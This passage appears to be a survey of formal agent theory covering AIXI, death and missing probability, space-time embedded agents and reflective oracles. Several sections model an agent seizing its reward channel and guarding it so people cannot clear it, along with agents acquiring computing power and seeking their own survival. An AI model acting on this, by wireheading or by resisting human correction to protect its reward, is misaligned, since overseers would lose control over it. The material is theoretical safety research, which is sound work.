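The agent also no longer has a special reason to wirehead. Honest work that was worth 60 is now worth −40, and the agent can escape this loss either by securing a perfect reward signal or by dying. Both are worth 0, so it would choose whichever was more certain and involved less loss along the way.

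Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. Its designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition that the agent might find a way around. The proposal is tentative, and they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects on more practical grounds that the agent would be fairly safe but not very useful. In the example, an agent that could shut down immediately would not do any honest work, since each step lowers its total reward by 0.4.

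### Survival makes the agent less cautious

AIXI must learn how dangerous its environment is, but its experience can never favor a risky environment over the same environment without death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment $\mu$ with its normalized version $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which removes death by rescaling the probabilities of the possible percepts to sum to one. On every history the agent can experience, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ predicts the percepts at least as well as $\mu$ does, so the ratio of AIXI's belief in $\mu$ to its belief in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ can only fall or stay the same. Only the agent's death would be evidence for $\mu$ over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

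They also prove that in a computable environment, safe or risky, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes.

A calculation, again an inference, shows how this affects protection. Suppose AIXI considers only two hypotheses, a 0.01 risk of death per step and no risk at all, and initially gives them equal weight. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of about 27%, and after 500 steps about 0.7%. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ten steps of protective work are worthwhile only if that probability is above about 28%. If AIXI first gets the chance to do the work after surviving 93 steps, it declines, although the true risk is still 0.01 per step and it had only a 39% chance of surviving that long.

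AIXI can go on believing that an action it has never tried might kill it. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and another is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience fits the risky and the normalized environments equally well, and it still believes that jumping might kill it. They conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever but not necessarily that it is immortal. This suggests that a wireheaded AIXI would keep avoiding lethal actions it had never tried, but would guard less and less against background risks it had survived.

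### Missing probability as ignorance

The death interpretation is open to dispute. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program may stop printing when nothing threatens the machine. A program may also represent the machine's destruction as endless blank percepts with reward 0, so no probability goes missing.

One proposal is that a program that stops has failed to make a prediction. The mixture then leaves part of its probability unallocated, so it represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Each member divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

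An agent with a credal set has no single expected value to maximize, so it needs another rule. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities do not add up. For the semimeasures at issue, it equals the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives:

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \min_{p \in \text{Core}(\nu)} \int f\,dp.$$

Here $f$ is the total discounted reward, $\nu$ is the semimeasure, and $\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the credal set. In effect, the agent assumes that all the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation. If the smallest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 reward forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the resulting value then equals the recursive value function, so the death and ignorance interpretations lead to the same behavior.

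The two interpretations differ if 0 is not the lowest reward. In the example with the dangerous action, the only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the dangerous policy a higher value than the death interpretation does. Calculating from their definition gives 4/3 instead of 2/3, because the agent assumes that even the worst continuation has a reward of 1 per step. Since the safe policy still has value 1, the agent now prefers the dangerous one.

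The ignorance interpretation also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 forever, so shifting the rewards changes every policy's value by the same amount. A third option is normalization, which ignores the hypotheses that make no prediction and rescales the rest. An agent that normalizes never expects its percepts to end.

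The table applies all three treatments to the idle-or-protect example, assuming that the entire 0.01 risk is missing probability. The values are inferred from the definitions.

| Treatment of missing probability | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | Idle 50, protect 74 | Idle 0, protect −9 |
| Ignorance, worst case assumed | Idle 50, protect 74 | Idle −50, protect −26 |
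| Normalization | Idle 100, protect 90 | Idle 0, protect −10 |

Whether a wireheaded AIXI protects itself from such a risk thus depends on how its designers interpret missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to settle the question. They say that the ignorance interpretation does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified form of normalization instead.

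### From rewards to general utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each whole history. They do this because Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. A utility function specified by users might give the agent a different goal.

Some histories end, so the designers must decide what an ended history is worth. Under the death interpretation, they can choose any value, not just 0 for every missing step. If they assign 1 for every missing step and keep rewards between 0 and 1, the agent behaves as it would with rewards between −1 and 0 and missing steps worth 0. Under the ignorance interpretation, an ended history gets the lowest utility of any infinite history that starts the same way. This implies that such an agent never values an ending above the worst continuation,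 so it cannot seek death for its own sake.

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$, and 0 if it never presses. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter ensure that an optimal policy exists by requiring $u$ to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility.

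The ignorance interpretation also has a computational advantage. If $u$ is continuous and an algorithm can approximate it from below, an algorithm can also approximate the optimal value from below. Under the death interpretation, this generally fails when rewards can be negative.

A general utility function removes the special role of the reward number, but it does not by itself prevent wireheading. This is an inference from the definition. Since $u$ depends only on actions and percepts, an agent that can rewrite its percepts can still fake success, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does with the delusion box. But general utility functions also allow for knowledge-seeking agents, which have no use for faked percepts. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth writes that he does not expect a utility function that is both safe and useful to be easy to write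 down. He also describes the paper as an early conference version without complete proofs.

### What the agent still cannot represent

Neither interpretation gives AIXI a model of its own code as part of the world, so it remains the Cartesian dualist that Wyeth and Hutter describe in their paper on embeddedness. It can expect its percepts to end, but action corruption, in which damage changes the machine's actions and leaves it running, does not count as death here. Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent could foresee such damage, and their equivalence between a reward learner and a survival agent relies on that ability.

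The learning theorems also assume that the true environment belongs to the class AIXI considers. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment that contains another AIXI is not lower semicomputable and therefore falls outside that class. The same is presumably true of a world that contains AIXI's own computation, so the theorems do not guarantee that an embedded AIXI would become confident of its survival.

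## Agents computed by their environment

The agents discussed so far all run on hardware that their environment cannot reach. Even Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent, whose code the environment can rewrite, depends on an infinitely fast device outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this device and lets the environment compute the agent. The last in its series of definitions contains no actions, percepts or reward. Whether the agent would seize its reward channel then becomes a question about which program scores highest.

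### From Legg's measure to a program in the world

AIXI's formula picks the best action. Shane Legg turned it around to measure intelligence, so that it takes any policy $\pi$ and gives it a score:

$$V(\pi,h) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid h) \sum_o \xi(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,r + V(\pi,hao)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ after history $h$, $\xi$ is a universal mixture of environments, and $r$ is the reward contained in the observation $o$. The score is the value of $V$ for the empty history. Legg admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the score finite. AIXI has the highest score, but the score does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. Orseau and Ring point out that an agent built to this definition would compute forever and never act.

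Stuart Russell had already accounted for limits on computation in 1995. His notion of bounded optimality compares only programs that a given computer can run. The computer runs the program for a short time at each step, such as 0.01 seconds, and takes a default action if the program hasn't chosen one by then.

Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas. They consider programs that use at most $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and at most $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which must hold both code and data. At each step the program $\pi_t$ outputs an action and also the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will replace it:

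$$V(\pi_t,h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o} \rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(hao) + V(\pi_{t+1},hao)\,\big]$$

The distribution $\rho$ gives the probabilities of what the environment will do, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The program receives only the latest observation, so it must write any information it will need later into its successor. The definition is uncomputable, but the program that satisfies it is an ordinary one that a computer of the stated size can run.

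This agent can rewrite itself, but the environment still cannot see or change its code. The next definition puts both code and memory into the environment. As with Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent, the program proposes a candidate successor and the environment decides which one will run. Since the environment can now write anything into the agent's memory, it no longer needs a separate observation. It can also read the action out of the candidate, so the action becomes redundant too. Only an exchange of programs remains:

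$$V(\pi_t,h) = \sum_{\pi'} \pi_t(\pi') \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi')\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(h') + V(\pi_{t+1},h')\,\big]$$

In this version, $h$ is the record of all programs and candidates up to and including $\pi_t$, $\pi'$ is the new candidate, and $h'$ is the record extended by $\pi'$ and $\pi_{t+1}$. The modifiable agent still received its true history, but here the environment can forge the history too.

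In the last step, the environment also does the computing. The probability $\pi_t(\pi')$, which used to come from the outside device, becomes one more prediction by $\rho$, and the two sums merge into one:

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

The sequence $\pi_{1:t}$ lists the agent's states from the first step to step $t$, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs at most $\tilde l$ bits long. There is no longer a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The length limit applies only to the initial program, which might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the number of bits that the programmers are ready to write. After the first step, the agent's length depends on the environment.

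| Definition | What runs the agent's program | Can the environment change code and memory? | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | A device outside | No | None |
| Resource-bounded, self-modifying | A device outside | No | Time per step, total memory |
| Space-embedded | An infinitely fast device outside | Yes | None |
| Space-time embedded | The environment | Yes | Length of the initial program |

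### An environment that singles out one program

Once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner can do as well in the long run as every other one in all environments. Orseau and Ring prove this by showing that for any agent $\pi$, there is an environment that always gives reward 0 to $\pi$ and reward 1 to every other agent. An environment outside the agent could not do this, because it receives only the agent's actions and so must treat agents that act alike the same way.

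By inference, attempting seizure does not help the program that such an environment singles out, so the reward-seizure conclusion cannot hold for every agent in every environment. An agent can be best only on average over $\rho$, and such an environment may have little weight in that average because it has to contain a description of the program it singles out. Under a simplicity prior, the environment that singles out a typical 1,000-bit program gets a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$.

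### Utility without a reward channel

In Legg's measure, the environment gives the agent a reward at each step. In the final equation, the utility $u$ is a function of the history of agent states, and the agent never receives it. Orseau and Ring note that the best program need not represent the utility function or the weights. They also say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. The environment then computes what follows.

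So the claim that the agent wants to seize its reward has no direct translation. The nearest equivalent is that running the highest-scoring initial program leads to the reward being seized. That program might plan, learn and reason about its utility, or it might do none of these.

A game in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), similar to the overheating game described earlier but simpler, shows how much the outside selection can do. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It can also crack the box open and take all ten, but only by reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to run backward. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Legg's measure cannot score this game, because the reward depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it does. The space-time embedded model treats the agent's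 heat as part of the environment.

The best program then depends on what $\rho$ contains, which again is an inference. If $\rho$ specifies the hash, the highest-scoring program already includes the answer. It takes ten prizes without heating up, and its only disadvantage is the added length of the answer. If the box picks a new hash that $\rho$ cannot predict, the best program takes one prize. In the first case, the maximization over programs does the hard computation outside the world, where it produces no heat.

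### A heart that has to survive

Orseau and Ring illustrate their definition with the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. The initial program is a square of cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. The program contains a pattern that they call its heart. The utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

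The best initial program maximizes the expected number of steps the heart survives. Orseau and Ring suggest that, if $\tilde l$ is large enough, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. The example resembles the survival agent, except that only the heart has to stay the same, so the rest of the agent can change freely.

We can put the invented numbers from the idle-or-protect example into this setting. A heart with no protection faces a risk of 0.01 per step and, with the discount factor of 0.99, is worth about 50. Now suppose that a program spends its first ten steps building a barrier that cuts the risk to 0.001. Its value is

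$$\frac{1-0.9801^{10}}{1-0.9801} + 0.9801^{10}\times\frac{1}{1-0.99\times 0.999} \approx 9.2 + 74.4 \approx 84.$$

Building the same barrier was worth only 74 before, because the agent earned nothing during the ten steps it took. Here the heart keeps earning utility while the barrier goes up, so building it doesn't reduce the reward. A program whose initial square already includes the barrier does even better, at 91. The barrier's only drawback is the space it takes up in the initial square, so the best program would include any barrier that fits, lowers the risk and doesn't displace something more useful.

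How the program can protect itself depends on which part of the environment determines its utility. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur and that the heart may drift away from its original cells. They suggest treating $\pi_t$ at later steps as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function uses. If the window stays fixed, a second heart elsewhere on the grid adds no value. If the window covers the whole grid and one intact heart anywhere is enough, the program can protect itself by copying its heart. Two unprotected hearts with independent risks of 0.01 have a value of about 67, compared with 50 for one.

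### A reward register inside the agent

Orseau and Ring do not discuss wireheading in this paper, so what follows is inferred from their definitions. Suppose the agent's state includes a register, meaning a few memory cells that hold a number between 0 and 1, and the utility at each step is that number. The designers intend people to enter a high number when the agent has done good work.

Suppose the register can hold only 0 or 1, and let the heart be the pattern of cells that encodes 1. The utility is then 1 when the cells show this pattern and 0 when they don't, exactly as in the heart example. The program that best preserves the heart is therefore also the best program for the register, whatever $\rho$ is. Since the register is part of the initial program, the best program may start with the register already set to 1 and never have to seize anything.

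With finer numbers, honest work can compete. The register's number is never lower than the heart's utility, so every program scores at least as much with the register as with the heart:

$$V_{\text{register}}(\pi_1) \ge V_{\text{heart}}(\pi_1)$$

An honest program therefore wins only if it scores more than the best program that sets and guards its own register. Suppose that honest work keeps the register at 0.6 and that nobody interferes with a program that works honestly. Honest work is then worth 60. A program that only sets its register to 1 is worth 50, because at each step there is a 0.01 risk that somebody notices and clears the register for good. A program that also spends ten steps on a barrier that cuts this risk to 0.001 is worth 84, so the best program sets its register and guards it. If no barrier could bring the risk below about 0.006, honest work would be best. Wireheading beats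 honest work here only when the program also protects the channel, as Cohen also argued.

In Cohen's argument, the agent first has to learn what its reward depends on. The register example needs no such learning, because the utility function is fixed in the definition and the selection of programs applies it directly. The result instead requires that guarding the register be possible under $\rho$ and that a program that does it fit into $\tilde l$ bits. If people re-entered the correct number at every step, for instance, a false entry would last only one step, and the best program would work honestly or influence the people who enter the numbers.

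Because $u$ can depend on the whole history, designers might try to reward a high number only when people entered it. But the environment computes both the agent and the people, so the equation doesn't distinguish between a change the agent makes and one somebody else makes. The designers would have to define $u$ so that it separates the two based on the sequence of states.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) describes something close to the register, with humans as the agents. It defines utility as a function of a single state, the pleasure minus the suffering present in the brain at that time. The paper is about personal identity and ethics rather than reward seizure, but one of its examples describes a kind of wireheading, in which a machine makes an agent believe that everyone else feels great while making them miserable. An agent whose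 reward is to feel what others seem to feel would use the machine, but an agent that gives weight to the utilities of other minds themselves would not.

### Counting cells everywhere

Orseau and Ring also mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the entire environment. This is possible because $\rho$ can be defined so that the later states $\pi_t$ include the whole environment, even though the initial program is limited to $\tilde l$ bits. Since utilities must lie between 0 and 1, we can score $n$ live cells as $n/(n+1000)$, which gives 0.5 for 1,000 cells and 0.9 for 9,000.

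With this utility, there is no reward channel to wirehead or protect. A program that alters its sensors or memory changes the score only by the few cells that it switches on or off. But by inference, the drive to expand remains, since filling the grid is now the goal itself. The program also has no reason to preserve itself except as a means to that goal. If it can turn itself into a pattern that keeps producing live cells without it, and that pattern scores higher, then the best program destroys itself.

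Such a pattern need not be intelligent. The Game of Life has patterns called guns, which emit gliders forever, and each glider adds five live cells as long as it hits nothing. On an otherwise empty grid, a small gun would outscore many complex programs. The equation selects the highest-scoring pattern, which we would call an agent only if the environment is difficult.

### When a program chooses its successor

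The choice of $\pi_1$ is made outside the world, but an agent inside the world can face a similar one. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the equation also describes a self-improving AI deciding what its next version should be. Unlike AIXI, a machine that follows Orseau and Ring's definition treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment and must establish that they will behave well. If its utility depends on the value of a register, it has a reason to look for a successor that will keep the register set and guarded, so it makes sense again to speak of what the agent wants.

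Fallenstein and Soares study whether such a machine can trust its successor. Their cautious design has a fallback action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The machine accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. To accept a suggestion to run a new version of the same design, the machine must prove that whatever the new version proves is true.

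By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove its own proofs are sound for a class of statements also proves every statement in that class, including the statement that the fallback is the worst policy available. The machine could then justify any action, such as dismantling the guards around its register. If it uses standard set theory instead, it cannot prove that its successor's proofs are sound, so it rejects even obviously safe rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

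They also describe a failure that needs no formal logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that somebody will press it later. Every version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Although the formal obstacle remains, building a guard should be less vulnerable to this informal version, because each unguarded step carries a risk, so waiting is worse than building now.

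One partial solution gives each version a slightly weaker theory than the one before it, so a machine that starts at the seventh level can rewrite itself only seven times. Another uses an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves the next one sound, but only for statements of a certain form. One such statement is that, for every $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world up to time $\ell$. In a computable environment, the statement that the register still reads 1 at every time $\ell$ has the same form. A machine built on this solution could presumably justify an unlimited series of rewrites that all preserve its seized register.

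### What the equation leaves open

The main gap in the framework is $\rho$, which Orseau and Ring concede "we greatly lack insight into." They suggest treating it as a universal mixture biased by everything the designers know, or as an accurate model of the real world, though they call the second option arguably unrealistic. They prove nothing about how the best program behaves, and they admit that the framework makes an agent's actions harder to reason about because it hides the interaction loop.

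Soares objects that the definition requires a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the world, so it says little about how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. He illustrates the difficulty with a predictor that considers only programs running for at most $t$ steps per turn. Considering these programs takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so any environment that computes it must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. Orseau and Ring's selection avoids this problem only because it happens outside the world.

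Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, praises the framework because it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent might evolve. But he concludes that this generality keeps it from being the basis of a solution. The framework assumes nothing about what the agent observes, so it provides no way to compute $\rho$ from observations. Wyeth and Hutter likewise think the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that so few assumptions make a useful theory of intelligence.

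These objections limit what we can predict from the register argument. A two-valued register matches a heart for every $\rho$, because the two utility functions are identical. But $\rho$ determines whether the best program can guard its register at all, and whether it does so by building walls, hiding or fighting people.

Hibbard's alternative is an agent that learns a model of itself. At each step it calculates from its record how much value followed each of its past actions. It uses this to learn to predict the value of actions, and takes the one with the highest prediction. It never plans more than one action ahead, so it needs no assumption about what it will be like later. If it gained value after past increases in its computing power, it can learn to seek more computing power. Hibbard compares this to predicting the rating of an improved chess program from its search depth before anyone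 has built it. But the agent's record covers only the steps it has survived, so it would presumably learn about losing computing power more easily than about being destroyed.

### The ordinary loop inside a larger world

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) also have the environment simulate the agent, but assume more about the environment. It must be able to simulate any algorithm, and every part of it must follow the same local rule. The Game of Life satisfies both conditions. The agent is an automaton within the environment, with one region of cells for its inputs, another for its outputs and a third for its internal state.

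They prove that the familiar division between agent and environment reappears if everything that can affect the internal state within some fixed number of steps lies in the input region. The automaton then behaves exactly like a policy with memory acting on a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state.

In the Game of Life, the internal state could be a block of 100 by 100 cells. Its next state depends on the block itself and the ring of 404 cells around it. Its state after two steps depends on the block and a surrounding ring two cells wide, which has 816 cells. The condition holds if the input region is this ring.

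This does not restore AIXI's protection from its environment. A glider that wrecks the block first passes through the ring, so in the model it is an input, and the damage is the automaton's update in response. The wrecked block still counts as a policy with memory, though perhaps a useless one. AIXI's separation also requires that no input can overwrite the policy, which the theorem does not guarantee. The input region may carry an external reward, although Lewandowski and colleagues do not require one. If it does, there is a reward channel again, and the automaton's outputs may be able to affect the cells that write to it.

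The automaton's planning is limited as well. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of its internal state limits its capacity, so it cannot produce some behaviors. Planning to seize and guard a channel could be one of them.

For an objective they use interactivity instead of reward:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Here $b$ is the automaton's behavior, meaning its inputs and outputs, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Interactivity is high when the next $T$ steps of behavior are complex on their own but easy to predict from the past. Constant output scores about 0 because it is simple on its own. Random noise also scores about 0 because the past doesn't help predict it. An automaton that repeats 1,000 random bits from its past scores nearly 1,000.

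Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity sets an upper and a lower bound on the highest interactivity it can reach. They also prove that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal under a version of interactivity based on prediction errors. In their experiments, the agent saw only its own previous actions. Deep linear networks sustained interactivity, with actions that looked like a slowly changing wave, while deep networks with the usual nonlinear units collapsed.

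An agent with this objective would not benefit from setting a register to its maximum, because a constant signal is worth nothing. But the experiment shows that an agent can score well without contact with the outside world, much like an agent behind a delusion box. More capacity raises the limit on interactivity, which suggests that an agent able to enlarge its own memory would have a reason to acquire more cells and defend the ones it has.

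## AIXI with a reflective oracle

AIXI, like Soares's predictor, cannot be part of any world it considers. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) fixes this but keeps the ordinary loop of actions and percepts. The resulting agent can consider worlds that contain reasoners as powerful as itself, including rivals that want the same reward channel.

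### Why AIXI cannot model an equal

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the same defect keeps AIXI from accurately modeling a game against another AIXI. This matters for reward seizure because, in the last step of the argument, the agent wins a contest against whoever tries to stop it.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to show that extra computing power does not help. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If the first is going to show heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But the first predicts that too, so it shows tails. No pair of fixed choices lets both players predict correctly and play well. If each program tries to predict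 the other by running it, neither finishes.

A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, does not solve the problem either, because it does not cover programs that use the halting oracle. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), every deterministic oracle has the same limitation. A stronger oracle makes the old ideal predictor computable, but it also adds new hypotheses, and the ideal predictor for the larger class is not computable even with the stronger oracle.

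### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the true probability when $T$ has access to the oracle $O$, and let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. For a program that always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy

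$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda_T^O(1\mid x) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer either way and may choose at random.

The "liar" program shows why the oracle needs this freedom. The program, which can access its own code through a standard construction, asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2. It then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

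1. If $1-q$ is above 1/2, the oracle must always say yes. Then $q=1$ and $1-q=0$, which is a contradiction.
2. If $1-q$ is below 1/2, the oracle must always say no. Then $q=0$ and $1-q=1$, which is also a contradiction.
3. The only remaining possibility is $q=1/2$. The program outputs 1 exactly half the time, the threshold equals the true probability, and the definition allows the oracle to answer at random.

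With a threshold of 0.9, the same reasoning implies that the oracle returns yes 10% of the time and the program outputs 1 the other 90%.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the definition in which the oracle picks a fixed number between 0.5 and 0.8 and answers every question about the program as if that number were the probability of a 1. This is called completion because it turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution.

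Another program can find the oracle's number by binary search. It queries the oracle at 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, and ten queries locate the number to within 1/1024. The searching program never has to run the program it is querying about, so two programs can predict each other without an infinite regress.

### Why such oracles exist

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that reflective oracles exist, though their general proof does not construct one. For a finite set of questions that refer only to each other, they give a simpler proof that turns the questions into a game. Each question has a player who chooses between yes and no. The player's payoff for yes is the probability that the program in the question outputs 1, and the payoff for no is the threshold $p$. Additional players ensure that whenever the program consults the oracle, it gets each answer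 with the probability that the main players have chosen.

Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In equilibrium, a player answers yes if the probability is above $p$, answers no if it is below, and can mix the two only if they are equal. These are the conditions that define the oracle. For the liar program, the payoff is $1-q$ for yes and $1/2$ for no, so the equilibrium is $q=1/2$.

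Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, go further and prove that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Their program searches as follows:

1. It lists all possible questions in a fixed order.
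2. At level $k$, it considers candidate oracles that answer the first $k$ questions, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$.
3. It runs the programs in these questions for $k$ steps, using the candidate as their oracle, and rejects the candidate if its answers contradict the results.
4. It extends a surviving candidate to level $k+1$, adjusting the earlier answers only slightly. If no extension survives, it goes back and tries another candidate.

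Each level has finitely many candidates, and a rounded copy of a true reflective oracle passes every test. The search therefore returns to each level only finitely often, and its answers converge.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that ordinary AIXI is not limit-computable, though a version that accepts a small loss of reward is. Reflective AIXI considers more worlds than AIXI does, yet it is easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly for this reason.

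### Building the agent

In reflective AIXI, an environment is a program with access to the oracle. According to the forum post *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, the program reads the whole history and the bits of the next observation it has already printed, then prints the next bit. As in AIXI, a mixture includes all these programs and gives simpler ones more weight.

The mixture must belong to the class, but the 2015 construction achieves this only for priors whose weights a program can compute to any desired precision. The usual simplicity weights, which involve the length of the shortest program, can only be approximated from below. Leike and colleagues extended the result to such weights by using the oracle to complete the mixture. The completed mixture belongs to the class and dominates every environment in it. In their later version, Wyeth and colleagues use a similar technique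 for mixtures of strategies, where a program queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities while still computing them.

The agent must then pick the best action. It can calculate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but it can never be sure that two values are exactly equal, because a tiny difference might show up at the next decimal place. The oracle avoids this problem. Suppose there are two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

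$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.7 and $\beta$ 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is equally good.

The agent's policy is now a program with access to the oracle. Environments are programs of the same kind, so the agent's environment class includes worlds where other agents follow the same type of policy.

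### What equals learn about each other

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and always choose the best response to their beliefs. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do. Finding a large class of strategies for which this holds is difficult because the best response to beliefs about the class must also be in the class.

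Leike and colleagues give an example using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They consider the class of strategies that cooperate until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

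The programs with access to a reflective oracle form a much larger class, which includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. These agents' performance depends on how much they know.

Leike and colleagues prove that when agents know the game and each other's strategies, mutually optimal strategies exist and programs with the oracle can carry them out. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and they remain optimal even after moves that no agent actually makes.

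Wyeth and colleagues prove that if a game repeats and the players know the game but not each other's strategies, play comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They find that the players don't also need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had said they do.

If the players do not know the game, best responses are no longer enough to reach equilibrium. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while and then picks again. Such agents converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable game, even if they initially don't know that the other players exist. However, they may not respond well to situations that never arise, because they cannot learn about them.

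Earlier results had seemed to rule out anything this general. John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games no class of strategies can satisfy four plausible conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class violates one of them, purity. Roughly, purity requires that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random strategy gives substantial probability. They construct a strategy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program will do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears in the list of programs, so at some step it takes an action that the constructed strategy would never take.

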